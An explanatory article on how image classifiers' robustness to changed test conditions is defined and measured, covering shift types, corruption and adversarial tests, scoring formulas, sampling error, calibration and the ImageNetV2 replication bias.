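# Measuring the robustness of image classifiers when test conditions change

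## What robustness of an image classifier means

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "mallard" or "school bus". Its robustness is, loosely, its ability to keep labeling images correctly when they differ from those its developers worked with because the lighting, the camera or the object's surroundings have changed. Robustness matters in medical imaging, self-driving cars and factory inspection, where conditions vary and errors can have serious consequences. Researchers have not agreed on one definition of robustness, and the definition a tester uses determines which images go into the test.

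### Training, testing and accuracy

Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers collect a training set of images with known labels and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the outputs match most of the labels. They also hold back some labelled images from the same source to form the standard test set. Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. For ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 object classes, the standard test set is usually a validation set of 50,000 images.

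Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on images held out from training, as Modas (2022) explains in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, and they typically assume that these images follow the same distribution as the training data. With 50,000 images and an accuracy near 80%, the random choice of images shifts the result by less than half a percentage point either way. The measurement is precise, but only for images from that distribution. If the training images contain a pattern that happens to predict the label but has no lasting connection with it, the test images contain it too, and a classifier that relies on it scores well on both.

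*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars whose developers added images from a game engine to its training data. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. It had learned to recognize the single texture that the engine used to draw every roadside.

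*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy often falls by as much as 30–40% between clean images and naturally degraded ones. *OODBench* (2026) tested newer vision-language models, which train on images paired with text, and all of them did significantly worse on its hard shifted images than on ordinary ones. A scoring model helped select the shifted images, so the selection may account for part of the drop.

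Standard accuracy is still somewhat useful for ranking models. *ConceptScope* (2025) divided an existing test set into typical and unusual cases, and models that did better on the typical cases also tended to do better on the unusual ones. However, standard accuracy does not predict how accurate a model will be once conditions change.

### How a distribution can shift

The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of an image x and its correct label y. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines a shift as any difference between the joint distributions in training and in testing. Many authors now call this distribution shift. The joint distribution factors in two ways, as P(y|x)P(x) or as P(x|y)P(y), and the main types of shift differ in which factor changes.

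In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, but the correct label for any given image does not, so P(y|x) stays the same. The textbook's example is a classifier of cats and dogs that is trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example, in which a model trained on one hospital's images loses accuracy on images from another hospital's equipment. The correct diagnosis for each image is unchanged, but the model was not trained on images that look like these.

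Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in P(y), the frequencies of the classes, while the images within each class look the same as before. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of waterbirds and 75% of landbirds. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 85%. If 90% of the birds are landbirds, its accuracy falls to 77%, even though its accuracy on each kind of bird is unchanged. This matters in practice because a training set may contain equal numbers of images from each of 1,000 classes that are not equally common in the world.

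The third type, concept shift, changes what the label means. If ornithologists split one species into two, some old photographs get new correct labels even though their pixels stay the same. Dive into Deep Learning uses an extreme example to show that no classifier can be robust to every shift. If all cats became "dogs" and all dogs became "cats" overnight, while the pictures stayed the same, no classifier could detect the switch from the images alone. Any claim of robustness therefore depends on an assumption about how the old and new distributions are related.

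These categories are harder to separate for photographs than their formulas suggest. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems where the input determines the label, and prior probability shift for problems where the label determines the input, as a disease determines its symptoms. A bird photograph fits both descriptions, because the bird causes the picture and a person then chooses the label by looking at the picture. The University of Pennsylvania's lecture notes *Distribution shift* make a practical distinction that can apply to any of these types. They separate a move to a new domain, such as from photographs to paintings, from a change in the proportions of subgroups that were all present before.

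### One photograph, four changes

A classifier that has to choose between "waterbird" and "landbird" might correctly label a photograph of a mallard on a pond at noon as "waterbird". Testers can then test that answer with four kinds of change.

Changes in test conditions can break a correlation. Suppose that in the training set 95 of every 100 waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds appear among trees. Water then predicts the label almost as well as the bird does. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. To test for it, the tester finds photographs of mallards in woodland and counts the errors on them separately. The tester doesn't have to edit any images, since only the pairing of bird and place is new.

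Testers can also change the background, for example by cutting a mallard out of a photograph of a pond and pasting it onto a picture of a kitchen floor. The bird's pixels stay the same, so if the classifier's answer changes, the cause must be the change of background or traces of the pasting. Modas mentions a fish on a grass field that a classifier took for a rabbit. Background tests overlap with tests of spurious correlations, because the pond may be the spurious feature. But a spurious feature can also be a watermark or a surface texture, and a kitchen floor may have had no link with the labels in training. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) treats reliance on backgrounds and bias towards texture as two separate shortcomings of ImageNet classifiers.

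The third kind of change affects the properties of the image. The mallard is still on its pond, but the image is darker, blurred, grainy or heavily compressed. Wang and colleagues sort such corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital changes, and trace them to ordinary causes. For example, a sensor in low light produces noise, and an object outside the focal plane appears blurred. These corruptions don't depend on the classifier, so a tester could prepare the images before it existed.

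An adversarial distortion, by contrast, depends on the classifier. A program searches for a small adjustment to the pixels that makes this classifier output "landbird". In Modas's formulation, the search maximises the classifier's loss, a numerical penalty for wrong answers, while keeping the size of the adjustment within a limit ε, the perturbation budget. The original and adjusted photographs may look identical to a person.

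### Competing uses of the word

A classifier can pass one of these tests and fail another, so it matters which one an author means by "robust", and this is often hard to tell. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, concludes that the notion is ill-defined. In healthcare alone, *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found eight concepts of robustness in 274 records, including robustness to altered inputs, missing data, wrong training labels and adversarial attacks.

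Some authors use "robustness" to mean adversarial robustness. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) notes that researchers widely interpret vulnerability to adversarial examples as a lack of robustness. This definition is the most exact of the three because the budget specifies which changes count. For some classifiers, it is even possible to prove that no change within a given range will alter the answer, which is called certified robustness. But the definition's scope is narrow. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, easily exceeds the usual budgets, as Drenkow and colleagues point out. Showing the mallard on a kitchen floor instead of a pond also exceeds them, so a guarantee for tiny changes does not cover it.

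Others use the word to mean stability under changes that no attacker causes. Wang and colleagues define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions, for a classifier whose training data contained none of them. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, writes that the word usually refers to immunity to distribution shifts of various forms. This use is closer to everyday conditions, but a classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail on some small, well-chosen distortion. It also matters what is supposed to stay stable, since a program that answers "waterbird" to every image never changes its answer but is useless. Hornischer adopts a definition of robustness as the relative stability of a stated target, such as performance in use, under specific interventions on something else.

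In its broadest use, robustness means accuracy on any new, independent data. In a related, older definition from learning theory, *Robustness and Generalization* (2010) calls a learning algorithm robust if all possible examples can be divided into regions so that a test example has a similar loss to any training example in its region. The paper proves that an algorithm generalises if and only if it has a weaker form of this property. This definition does not involve a shift in the data. When the broad use is applied to shifted images, it counts all errors, including those that the shift did not cause. For example, a classifier with 70% accuracy on both the original and the shifted images has lost no accuracy to the shift, but it still misclassifies 30% of the shifted images. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* objects that evaluations rely on accuracy in this way without a theoretical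 justification.

Narrower terms also vary in meaning from paper to paper. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" for accuracy on shifted images divided by accuracy on standard ones, and warns that Taori and colleagues defined it as accuracy beyond what a baseline predicts. Figures for "effective robustness" from two papers may therefore measure different quantities.

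### Robustness as a question about causes

Drenkow and colleagues examined how researchers defined robustness when no adversary was involved. They searched the literature from January 2012 to July 2021 and kept 53 studies, few of which contained a formal mathematical definition. Nearly half of the studies they excluded dealt only with adversarial robustness, although their search terms had not mentioned adversaries.

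One proposed substitute for the missing definition is a causal account of how an image is produced. A task, such as naming the bird in a picture, separates the objects of interest from their environment, which includes the weather, the lighting and other things in the scene. A sensor records the scene, and a rendering step, such as compression, may then alter the recording. The image and the task together determine the label.

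On this account, a corrupted image is an improbable sample from an unchanged process, in which the environment, the sensor or the rendering has taken a rare value. A distribution shift is a change in the probabilities of that process. The account's example is a classifier of street signs for one region. Snow is part of the original process there, even if it rarely falls, but moving to another country changes the process because the signs and scenery are different. To test robustness to snow, the tester makes what causal theorists call a soft intervention, replacing the usual distribution of weather with one in which snow is common and leaving the signs unchanged.

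Fog over the mallard's pond fits this scheme easily. The mallard in the wood fits less well, since neither mallards nor woods are rare, though the combination may be. The scheme excludes adversarial distortions by design. An attacker sets the pixels to target a particular classifier, while fog and sensor noise occur whatever classifier is in use. The review also cites doubts about how closely robustness to adversarial distortions is related to robustness to distortions such as fog and sensor noise.

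This account is useful mainly because it requires testers to state how likely each condition is. Common corruption scores weight all conditions equally, although some may occur more often than others. But the probabilities are usually unknown, and the studies in the review linked their artificial corruptions to real frequencies loosely, if at all. The border between corruption and shift also depends on the tester's assumptions. If the assumed process gives fog a probability of zero, a foggy photograph counts as a shift instead of a corruption. Wang and colleagues class all corruptions as covariate shift. The test images are the same under either description, so the disagreement affects how to interpret a result more than how to obtain it.

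A later paper turns the causal idea into a measurement. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, start from the fact that distortions seldom come singly. In dim light a photographer may open the aperture, lengthen the exposure and raise the sensor's sensitivity, so that one image has a shallow depth of field, motion blur and noise together. A test of blur alone does not represent it. They therefore ask about the camera setting behind the distortions. For a setting V that changes from v to v′, the average causal effect is

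E[M | do(V = v′)] − E[M | do(V = v)],

where M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "do" means that, hypothetically, every image had been taken with that setting. The result is a change in accuracy, and a classifier is robust to the setting if it is close to zero. The method can work from ordinary images without new interventions, but it needs a diagram of which factors influence which, and a record of the important ones. Public image collections have often lost that record, because their makers removed the camera data.

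### The correct label must survive

All these tests require that the changed image keep the same correct label. Darkening the photograph of the mallard far enough turns it into a black rectangle, which has no correct label. Drenkow and colleagues note that heavy noise or blur can make an image unrecognisable even to people, and that a definition of robustness has to specify how well a classifier should perform between that extreme and the tiny changes made by an adversary. They suggest human performance, reference models and the needs of the application as possible standards.

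An adversarial budget can also be too large. If the pixels can change enough, the search could turn the mallard into a pheasant, and "landbird" would then be the right answer. Modas therefore requires changes to preserve the meaning of the image, but adds that what people can perceive is subjective. Researchers commonly use the numerical size of the change as a rough substitute.

In some tests, the correct answer should change. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes edits that swap the colours of objects or move an object to the other side of a scene, after which models often repeat their old answer. Repeating it is an error in these tests, so the tester has to determine the correct label of every altered image before counting mistakes. Errors in the original labels make this harder. Under concept shift, the correct label changes even though the image does not, and in severe cases the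 remedy is to collect new labels and retrain the model.

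## Choosing what to measure

A robustness score combines a classifier's results over a set of changed images. Before running a test, the tester must decide which changes to include, how strong they may be and how to combine the results. The choice of how to combine the results can alone move a score by more than 30 percentage points.

### Which changes, and how strong

The changes to test should come from the conditions in which people will use the classifier. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, started from a checklist of hazards in computer vision, which covers the light source, the medium between object and camera, the object and the camera. They kept the 954 of its 1,470 entries that were relevant to changes in an image. They compared 50 ready-made image transformations with these entries, judged 45 relevant to safety and chose eight for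 their experiment, including frost, defocus blur and changes of brightness. A checklist makes it harder to overlook a hazard, though it does not show how often each one occurs.

Hu and colleagues used human vision to decide how strongly to alter the test photographs. About 2,000 people saw original and altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and judged whether they showed a car. The researchers placed each alteration on a scale of visual change, where 0 means no visible loss of quality, and found the point at which human accuracy fell significantly. For artificial frost, this was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images in ten classes, so a limit found for one kind of image may not hold for another. Below the limit, the classifier should lose no accuracy either. This requirement makes sense for a system that takes over a visual task from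 people, such as driving, but less sense where people do the task badly.

Such experiments require a lot of resources, so many testers use fixed levels instead. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied each corruption at five severities, because noise that is harmless at a low level can be destructive at a high one. For adversarial distortions, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends a curve that shows the share of images still classified correctly as the budget ε grows. Testing at a single budget gives only one point on that curve. If the curves of two classifiers cross, their ranking reverses as the budget grows, and the same can happen as fog or darkness increases.

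### Four formulas

Let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to image x, y the correct label, and c(x) the image after a change c from the chosen set C. P stands for the share of images for which a statement is true. If each change has a weight w(c), and the weights add up to 1, the expected accuracy is

A_mean = Σ w(c) · P[f(c(x)) = y].

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy across corruptions, weighted by each corruption's approximate frequency in the world. But their summary score, the mean corruption error, gives every type of corruption equal weight.

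The accuracy in the worst condition is

A_worst = min over c of P[f(c(x)) = y].

Worst-group accuracy, common in tests for spurious correlations, has the same form, with groups of images in place of changes.

If each image meets its own worst change, the accuracy is

A_each = P[f(c(x)) = y for every c in C].

An image now counts as correct only if the classifier gets every version of it right. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a similar measure for video, counting a frame as correct only if the classifier is also right on the neighbouring frames, up to ten on either side. Accuracy under adversarial attack is normally measured this way too, with C as the set of all distortions within the budget. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it with the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, their formula applies the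 same distortion to every image, which is a weaker test.

The fourth measure, consistency, leaves out the correct label:

K = Σ w(c) · P[f(c(x)) = f(x)].

Hendrycks and Dietterich measured the probability that a classifier's label flips when an image changes slightly. They made short sequences in which each frame differs a little from the one before. When the scale changed, the network ResNet-18 gave the next frame a different label 15.6% of the time.

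For any classifier and any set of changes, A_each is at most A_worst, and A_worst is at most A_mean. These values can differ greatly. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a conventionally trained network on CIFAR-10. Under mild random noise, the network kept the correct label 97.6% of the time on images it had originally classified correctly. Under the strongest attacks, its accuracy was zero. An intermediate measure, the share of images that stayed correct under at least 99% of random changes, was 89.8%.

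These noise figures leave out images that the network got wrong from the start, and this affects the ranking of models. A second network, trained on adversarial distortions, kept 99.6% of its correct answers under the same noise and so looks better. But its accuracy on unaltered images was 83.8%, against 94.9% for the first network. Multiplying the two figures for each network gives the share of all images that were right before the noise and stayed right under it, about 93% for the conventional network and 84% for the other. A tester has to state which images are in the denominator. (Neither figure is effective robustness as Taori and colleagues define it.)

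### One classifier, four scores

Suppose a wildlife camera sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Its classifier is right on 88% of images in daylight, 84% at dusk and 50% at night. Daylight makes up 80% of use, dusk 15% and night 5%. The expected accuracy is

0.80 × 88 + 0.15 × 84 + 0.05 × 50 = 85.5%.

With equal weights it is (88 + 84 + 50) / 3 = 74%, and in the worst condition it is 50%.

If a tester has images of the same 100 scenes in daylight, at dusk and at night, and the classifier gets 88, 84 and 50 of them right, then the share it gets right in all three conditions lies between 22% and 50%. It cannot exceed 50% because the classifier gets only 50 scenes right at night, and it reaches 50% if the classifier also gets those scenes right in daylight and at dusk. The lower limit is 22% because the classifier makes 12 + 16 + 50 = 78 errors, which affect 78 different scenes if no scene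 fails twice, and fewer if some do. If errors in the three conditions were independent, the share would be 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.50, or about 37%.

The three accuracies cannot narrow this range, so the tester has to keep the result for each image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, give the general rule for two conditions. If a classifier gets a of n images right in one condition and b in the other, the number k that it gets right in both satisfies

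max(0, a + b − n) ≤ k ≤ min(a, b).

Accuracy falls by only four points between daylight and dusk, but this is the net result of losses and gains. By the rule, between 72 and 84 of the 100 scenes are classified correctly both times. If the number is 84, four scenes go from right to wrong and none improves. If it is 72, 16 go from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, so 28 labels change. With only two possible labels, consistency between daylight and dusk could therefore be anywhere from 72% to 96%.

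Records for each image also help a tester decide what to photograph next. Wei and colleagues ranked images by the average probability a classifier gave the correct class under artificial corruptions, then examined failures on photographs of those images taken from a screen. Across 44 classifiers, the 20% of images ranked riskiest contained 67% of the failures under mild conditions, compared with 58% when the ranking used confidence on the unaltered image.

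### Matching the measure to the use

Expected accuracy suits a use in which the errors add up and the mix of conditions is known, such as a biologist's estimate of bird numbers from thousands of camera images. For the mix above, expected accuracy is 85.5%. The equal average of 74% describes an actual use only if the three conditions are equally common. It is a convention for cases where the weights are unknown.

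The average changes with the mix of conditions, as it did under label shift. If the biologist moves the camera to a site where half of the images are taken at night, 40% in daylight and 10% at dusk, the expected accuracy drops to 68.6%. The worst-condition accuracy stays at 50%, and no mix of these three conditions can bring the average below it. This makes it the safer figure when the mix is unknown or likely to change. It is also fairer when some users are always in the worst condition, like a colleague who studies only nocturnal birds.

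The per-image worst case is the right measure when someone will search for a change that causes an error. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) assigns worst-case measures to malicious settings and security research, and probabilistic measures to ordinary use, where a worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary. However, the worst case can matter even without an attacker. If a car brakes as soon as one video frame appears to show an obstacle, a single wrong frame matters however many others are right.

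Consistency is useful when correct labels are missing, since the tester needs only the classifier's answers before and after the change. Hendrycks and Dietterich add that erratic answers undermine users' trust. However, a classifier can be consistently wrong, so consistency can supplement accuracy but not replace it.

### Sampling error

The random choice of test images makes any accuracy figure vary slightly. For a true accuracy p and n independent images, the standard error, the typical size of this variation, is

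SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95% of measured accuracies fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. At 75% accuracy, this margin is 8.5 percentage points with 100 images and 0.85 points with 10,000, so using a hundred times as many images makes the margin only ten times smaller.

This affects how a tester should divide the images among the conditions. If 10,000 images follow the mix of use in the example, only 500 are night images, and the margin of error on night accuracy is 4.4 points. With about 3,333 images from each condition, that margin falls to 1.7 points. The tester can still compute the expected accuracy by applying the weights afterwards, and the margin on that figure rises only from about 0.7 to 0.9 points.

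It also matters whether a classifier must be shown to have kept its accuracy or passes unless it is shown to have lost some. Hu and colleagues accept a classifier only if they can be 95% confident that its accuracy has not dropped. For the network ResNet-50 under one kind of noise, the estimated drop was 0.45 points with a standard error of 0.61, so the upper limit was 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1.5 points. The network failed the check, even though the data were also compatible with no drop. It would have passed under the opposite rule, which accepts a classifier unless the data prove a drop.

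### Why the lowest group looks too bad

Sampling error also tends to make worst-case accuracy look lower than it is. Suppose a tester has 20 groups of 100 images, and the classifier's true accuracy is 75% in each. The standard error for each group is 4.33 points. The lowest of 20 random errors is on average 1.87 standard errors below zero, so the lowest measured accuracy will be about 75 − 1.87 × 4.33, or 67%. Reporting this figure would wrongly suggest that the classifier is weaker on that group than on the others.

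*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies the opposite problem, in which the best of several results in an experiment looks better than it is. Picking the highest or lowest result favors results that chance has pushed in that direction. The simplest remedy is to choose the group and measure it on different images. In cross-fitting, the tester uses half of each group's images to find the lowest-scoring group and the other half to measure it, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. In the example, this gives 75% on average, which is the correct value.

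But each half contains only 50 images per group, so the tester is more likely to pick a group that is not really the worst. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) makes the same objection to data splitting. If the tester picks the wrong group, the estimate is right for that group but too high for the true minimum. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting worked best when the alternatives were similar, correction by resampling often did well when they differed moderately, and the uncorrected figure was best when the differences were large. The night images in the earlier example are a case of a large difference, since chance cannot explain a gap of 34 points with 500 images.

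Another approach is to estimate how much true accuracy varies across all the groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the variance of the measured group accuracies equals, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance. The tester can therefore estimate the true variance by subtracting the average sampling variance from the measured variance. For groups of 100 images at 75% accuracy, the sampling variance is 75 × 25 / 100 = 18.75 squared percentage points. If the measured variance is also about 18.75, chance is enough to explain it, and there is no evidence of a weak group.

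Suppose instead that the measured variance is 43.75. The estimated true variance is 25, or 57% of the total, so the tester can shrink each group's distance from the mean to 57% of its measured size. If the mean is 75%, a group measured at 60% gets a corrected estimate of 75 − 0.57 × 15, or about 66%. This is a form of empirical Bayes estimation, one of the remedies that *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) mentions. The paper also warns that such estimates are about right on average over the groups but biased for any particular one. A weak group will look better than it is, so the report should also include the uncorrected figure when safety is at stake.

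The confidence limit also needs a correction. In the example, the ordinary one-sided 95% upper limit for the group measured at 67% is 67 + 1.645 × 4.33, or 74%, which wrongly excludes the true value. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes an interval that allows for the largest of n random errors instead of a single one. With 20 groups, this interval raises the multiplier from 1.645 to about 2.80 and the limit to 79%.

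Many testers compute intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples, with replacement, from the results they already have. This exaggerates the differences between groups, because each new sample adds a second layer of sampling variance to the one already in the results. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups that all had a true accuracy of 80%. In 1,000 runs, the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero. After they subtracted both layers of sampling variance, the interval contained zero in more than 99% of runs.

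### Calibration

Most classifiers also state a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that should equal the probability that the label is right. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts N images into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_m/N) · |acc_m − conf_m|,

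where n_m is the number of images in bin m, and acc_m and conf_m are their accuracy and average confidence.

Calibration differs from accuracy. A classifier that is right half the time and assigns a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated, though not very useful. Suppose the wildlife classifier assigns a confidence of 0.855 to every image. Over the original mix its accuracy is 85.5%, so its ECE is zero, even though it is overconfident by 35.5 points at night. At the new site, where accuracy is 68.6%, the ECE is 16.9 points. Anyone who uses the confidence to decide which images a person should check will then trust too many wrong labels. Wei and colleagues point out that confidence can also fall below the acceptance threshold while the label stays correct, a loss that accuracy does not show.

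Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as changes in the scanner used for mammograms, the stain used on tissue slides or the country where retinal photographs were taken. They measured the ECE and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The ECE can change with the choice of bins. The Brier score needs no bins, but it combines calibration with accuracy.

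One of the methods they compared, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This changes the confidence but not the order of the classes, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same. Developers normally choose the constant using images from the standard distribution. Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibration under shift improved when they added photographs of textures unrelated to the task and set the target for these to equal probabilities for all classes. About one texture photograph for every ten ordinary images was enough. This simple change did at least as well as a newer method designed for shifted data.

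On several tasks, however, the same change made calibration on the standard test set worse, sometimes substantially. A developer who looked only at standard images would have rejected the method that worked best under shift. For ensembles, which average the outputs of several models, using the texture photographs often did harm, and ordinary temperature scaling of each model before averaging worked better. Whichever correction the researchers applied, models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, but correcting them still helped.

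## Getting new test data that can be trusted

Every measure of robustness depends on the test images being labeled correctly and the tester knowing how they differ from the training data, and both are hard to ensure. In 2019, researchers collected a second test set for ImageNet by closely following the original procedure, and every classifier lost more than ten points of accuracy on it. Much of that loss probably came from how the researchers chose the images.

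### Repeating the ImageNet collection

ImageNet's makers searched for images of each class on sites such as Flickr, a photo-sharing service. They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out the images that showed the class. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated these steps. They took candidate images uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals and showed them to workers in grids of 48, with instructions based on the original ones.

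At least ten workers saw each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it as an example of the class. It is a rough measure of how easily people recognize the object. A low value may mean that the label is wrong, or only that the object is small or unusual.

The grids also contained images from the original validation set, which let Recht and colleagues estimate the distribution of selection frequencies in each ImageNet class. They then drew ten new images per class to match that distribution. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that range. The result was ImageNetV2, a test set of 10,000 images.

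Accuracy on ImageNetV2 was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original validation set. The best classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let S be the old test set, D the distribution it came from, and S′ and D′ the new ones. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

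The last bracket is sampling error, about one point either way for 10,000 images. The first bracket measures overfitting to the test set. Researchers had spent years choosing designs by their scores on the same 50,000 images, which might have made those scores too high. But each point gained on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. With overfitting, newer classifiers should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. This leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions, as the most likely cause. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this test would miss overfitting that raised every classifier's score on the old images by the same number of points.

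The ImageNetV2 researchers drew two other test sets from the same candidate images. One used images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. Its average frequency was 0.85, and accuracy was 3.2 points below the original. The other used the ten most frequently selected images in each class. Its average was 0.93, and accuracy was 2.1 points above the original. ImageNetV2 itself had an average of 0.73, and accuracy was 11.8 points below the original. The researchers had reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels, yet accuracy differed by about 14 points between the highest and lowest.

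A simple model shows how a small change in difficulty could produce this pattern. Suppose that the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that a classifier with skill s labels an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy is then

A = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

With σ² = 1, raising μ from 0 to 0.5 lowers one classifier's accuracy from 80% to 69% and another's from 60% to 46%. The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to their results gives almost the same figures. They offer the model as an illustration, since nobody has measured "difficulty" independently of the classifiers' errors.

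### How matching the images created a bias

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the images in ImageNetV2 were harder to recognize than those in the original validation set, and that matching the two sets on selection frequency hid the difference. ImageNetV2's average selection frequency was slightly higher, 0.73 against 0.71, so its images should have been no harder.

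Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select an image. The errors average out over images chosen at random, but not over those chosen because of their estimates. Suppose there are two kinds of mallard photograph, clear ones that 90% of people would select and unclear ones that 60% would select. ImageNet has already been filtered, so 80% of its mallard photographs are clear, compared with only 20% of the unfiltered candidates from Flickr. The tester takes one image from each source, each selected by eight out of ten workers.

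The chance of exactly eight selections is 19.4% for a clear photograph and 12.1% for an unclear one. Among the ImageNet images with this result, the share of clear photographs is

(0.8 × 19.4) / (0.8 × 19.4 + 0.2 × 12.1), or about 86%.

Among the Flickr images it is

(0.2 × 19.4) / (0.2 × 19.4 + 0.8 × 12.1), or about 29%.

Among images with a measured selection frequency of 80%, the average true frequency is therefore 86% for ImageNet images and 69% for Flickr images. A tester who treats the two groups as equivalent will, on average, replace ImageNet images with harder Flickr images.

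Researchers cannot detect this error from the data they used for matching. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand also lands heads every time, and they would have to flip it again to distinguish it from a rigged one.

Assigning more workers to each image reduces the bias but never removes it. In a simplified model with n workers per image, the matched set is a mixture of the intended distribution, with weight n/(n + k), and the unfiltered candidates, with weight k/(n + k). The constant k describes how selection frequencies are spread among the candidates. With k = 4 and ten workers, in effect 29% of the matched set comes from the unfiltered candidates.

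To measure the actual bias, Engstrom and colleagues showed both test sets to new workers, 40 for each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, which put ImageNetV2 4.5 points behind when it had seemed to be two points ahead. Both figures were higher than before, probably because only workers with good records could take part. However, the workers could not tell which set an image came from, so restricting who took part is unlikely to have created the difference. The 2019 data also fit the explanation, since the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten.

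They then estimated what accuracy on ImageNetV2 would be if its true selection frequencies matched those of the original test set. Reweighting the images by the new measurements reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Estimates from 40 workers are still noisy, so some bias remained. A standard correction that leaves out one worker at a time reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5.

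The figure of 3.6 depends on the model, but three different estimates and the original data all support the direction of the correction. The estimate of the remaining gap may also be too large, because the model ignores differences in strictness between workers. In addition, the original images passed two rounds of selection, years apart and perhaps by slightly different standards, while the new images passed only one. After the correction, each point gained on the old images corresponds to 1.01 points on the new ones, with a margin of 0.09, so newer classifiers no longer have a clear extra advantage. Overfitting would make their gains smaller on the new images, and there is still no sign of that.

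The classifiers made more errors on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet test set, mostly because ImageNetV2's images were less recognizable. Their accuracy should fall less on a new sample whose images are as recognizable as the original ones.

### Test sets that are difficult by design

Other test sets depart from ImageNet on purpose, and each method of collection limits what the resulting accuracy means.

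For ObjectNet, the organizers asked people to take new photographs and controlled the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes. This removes photographers' habits that a classifier could exploit, such as showing a chair upright and from the front. It also makes unusual positions far more common than they are in daily life, so accuracy on ObjectNet does not estimate accuracy in a typical home. The classes are limited to objects that contributors can position as instructed, which excludes volcanoes, for example. ObjectNet also differs from ImageNet in several ways at once, so the overall drop in accuracy does not show which difference caused it.

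ImageNet-A contains unedited photographs that two versions of the network ResNet-50 misclassified. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose 200 ImageNet classes for which confusion would be a serious mistake. They downloaded images from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and ran both networks on ten crops of each image. They deleted an image if any crop received the correct label, or if either network gave the correct class a confidence above 15%. They then kept at most 15 images for each type of confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, and reviewed the remaining images by hand. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 downloaded images to 8,925 after the main filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions and 80 in the final set.

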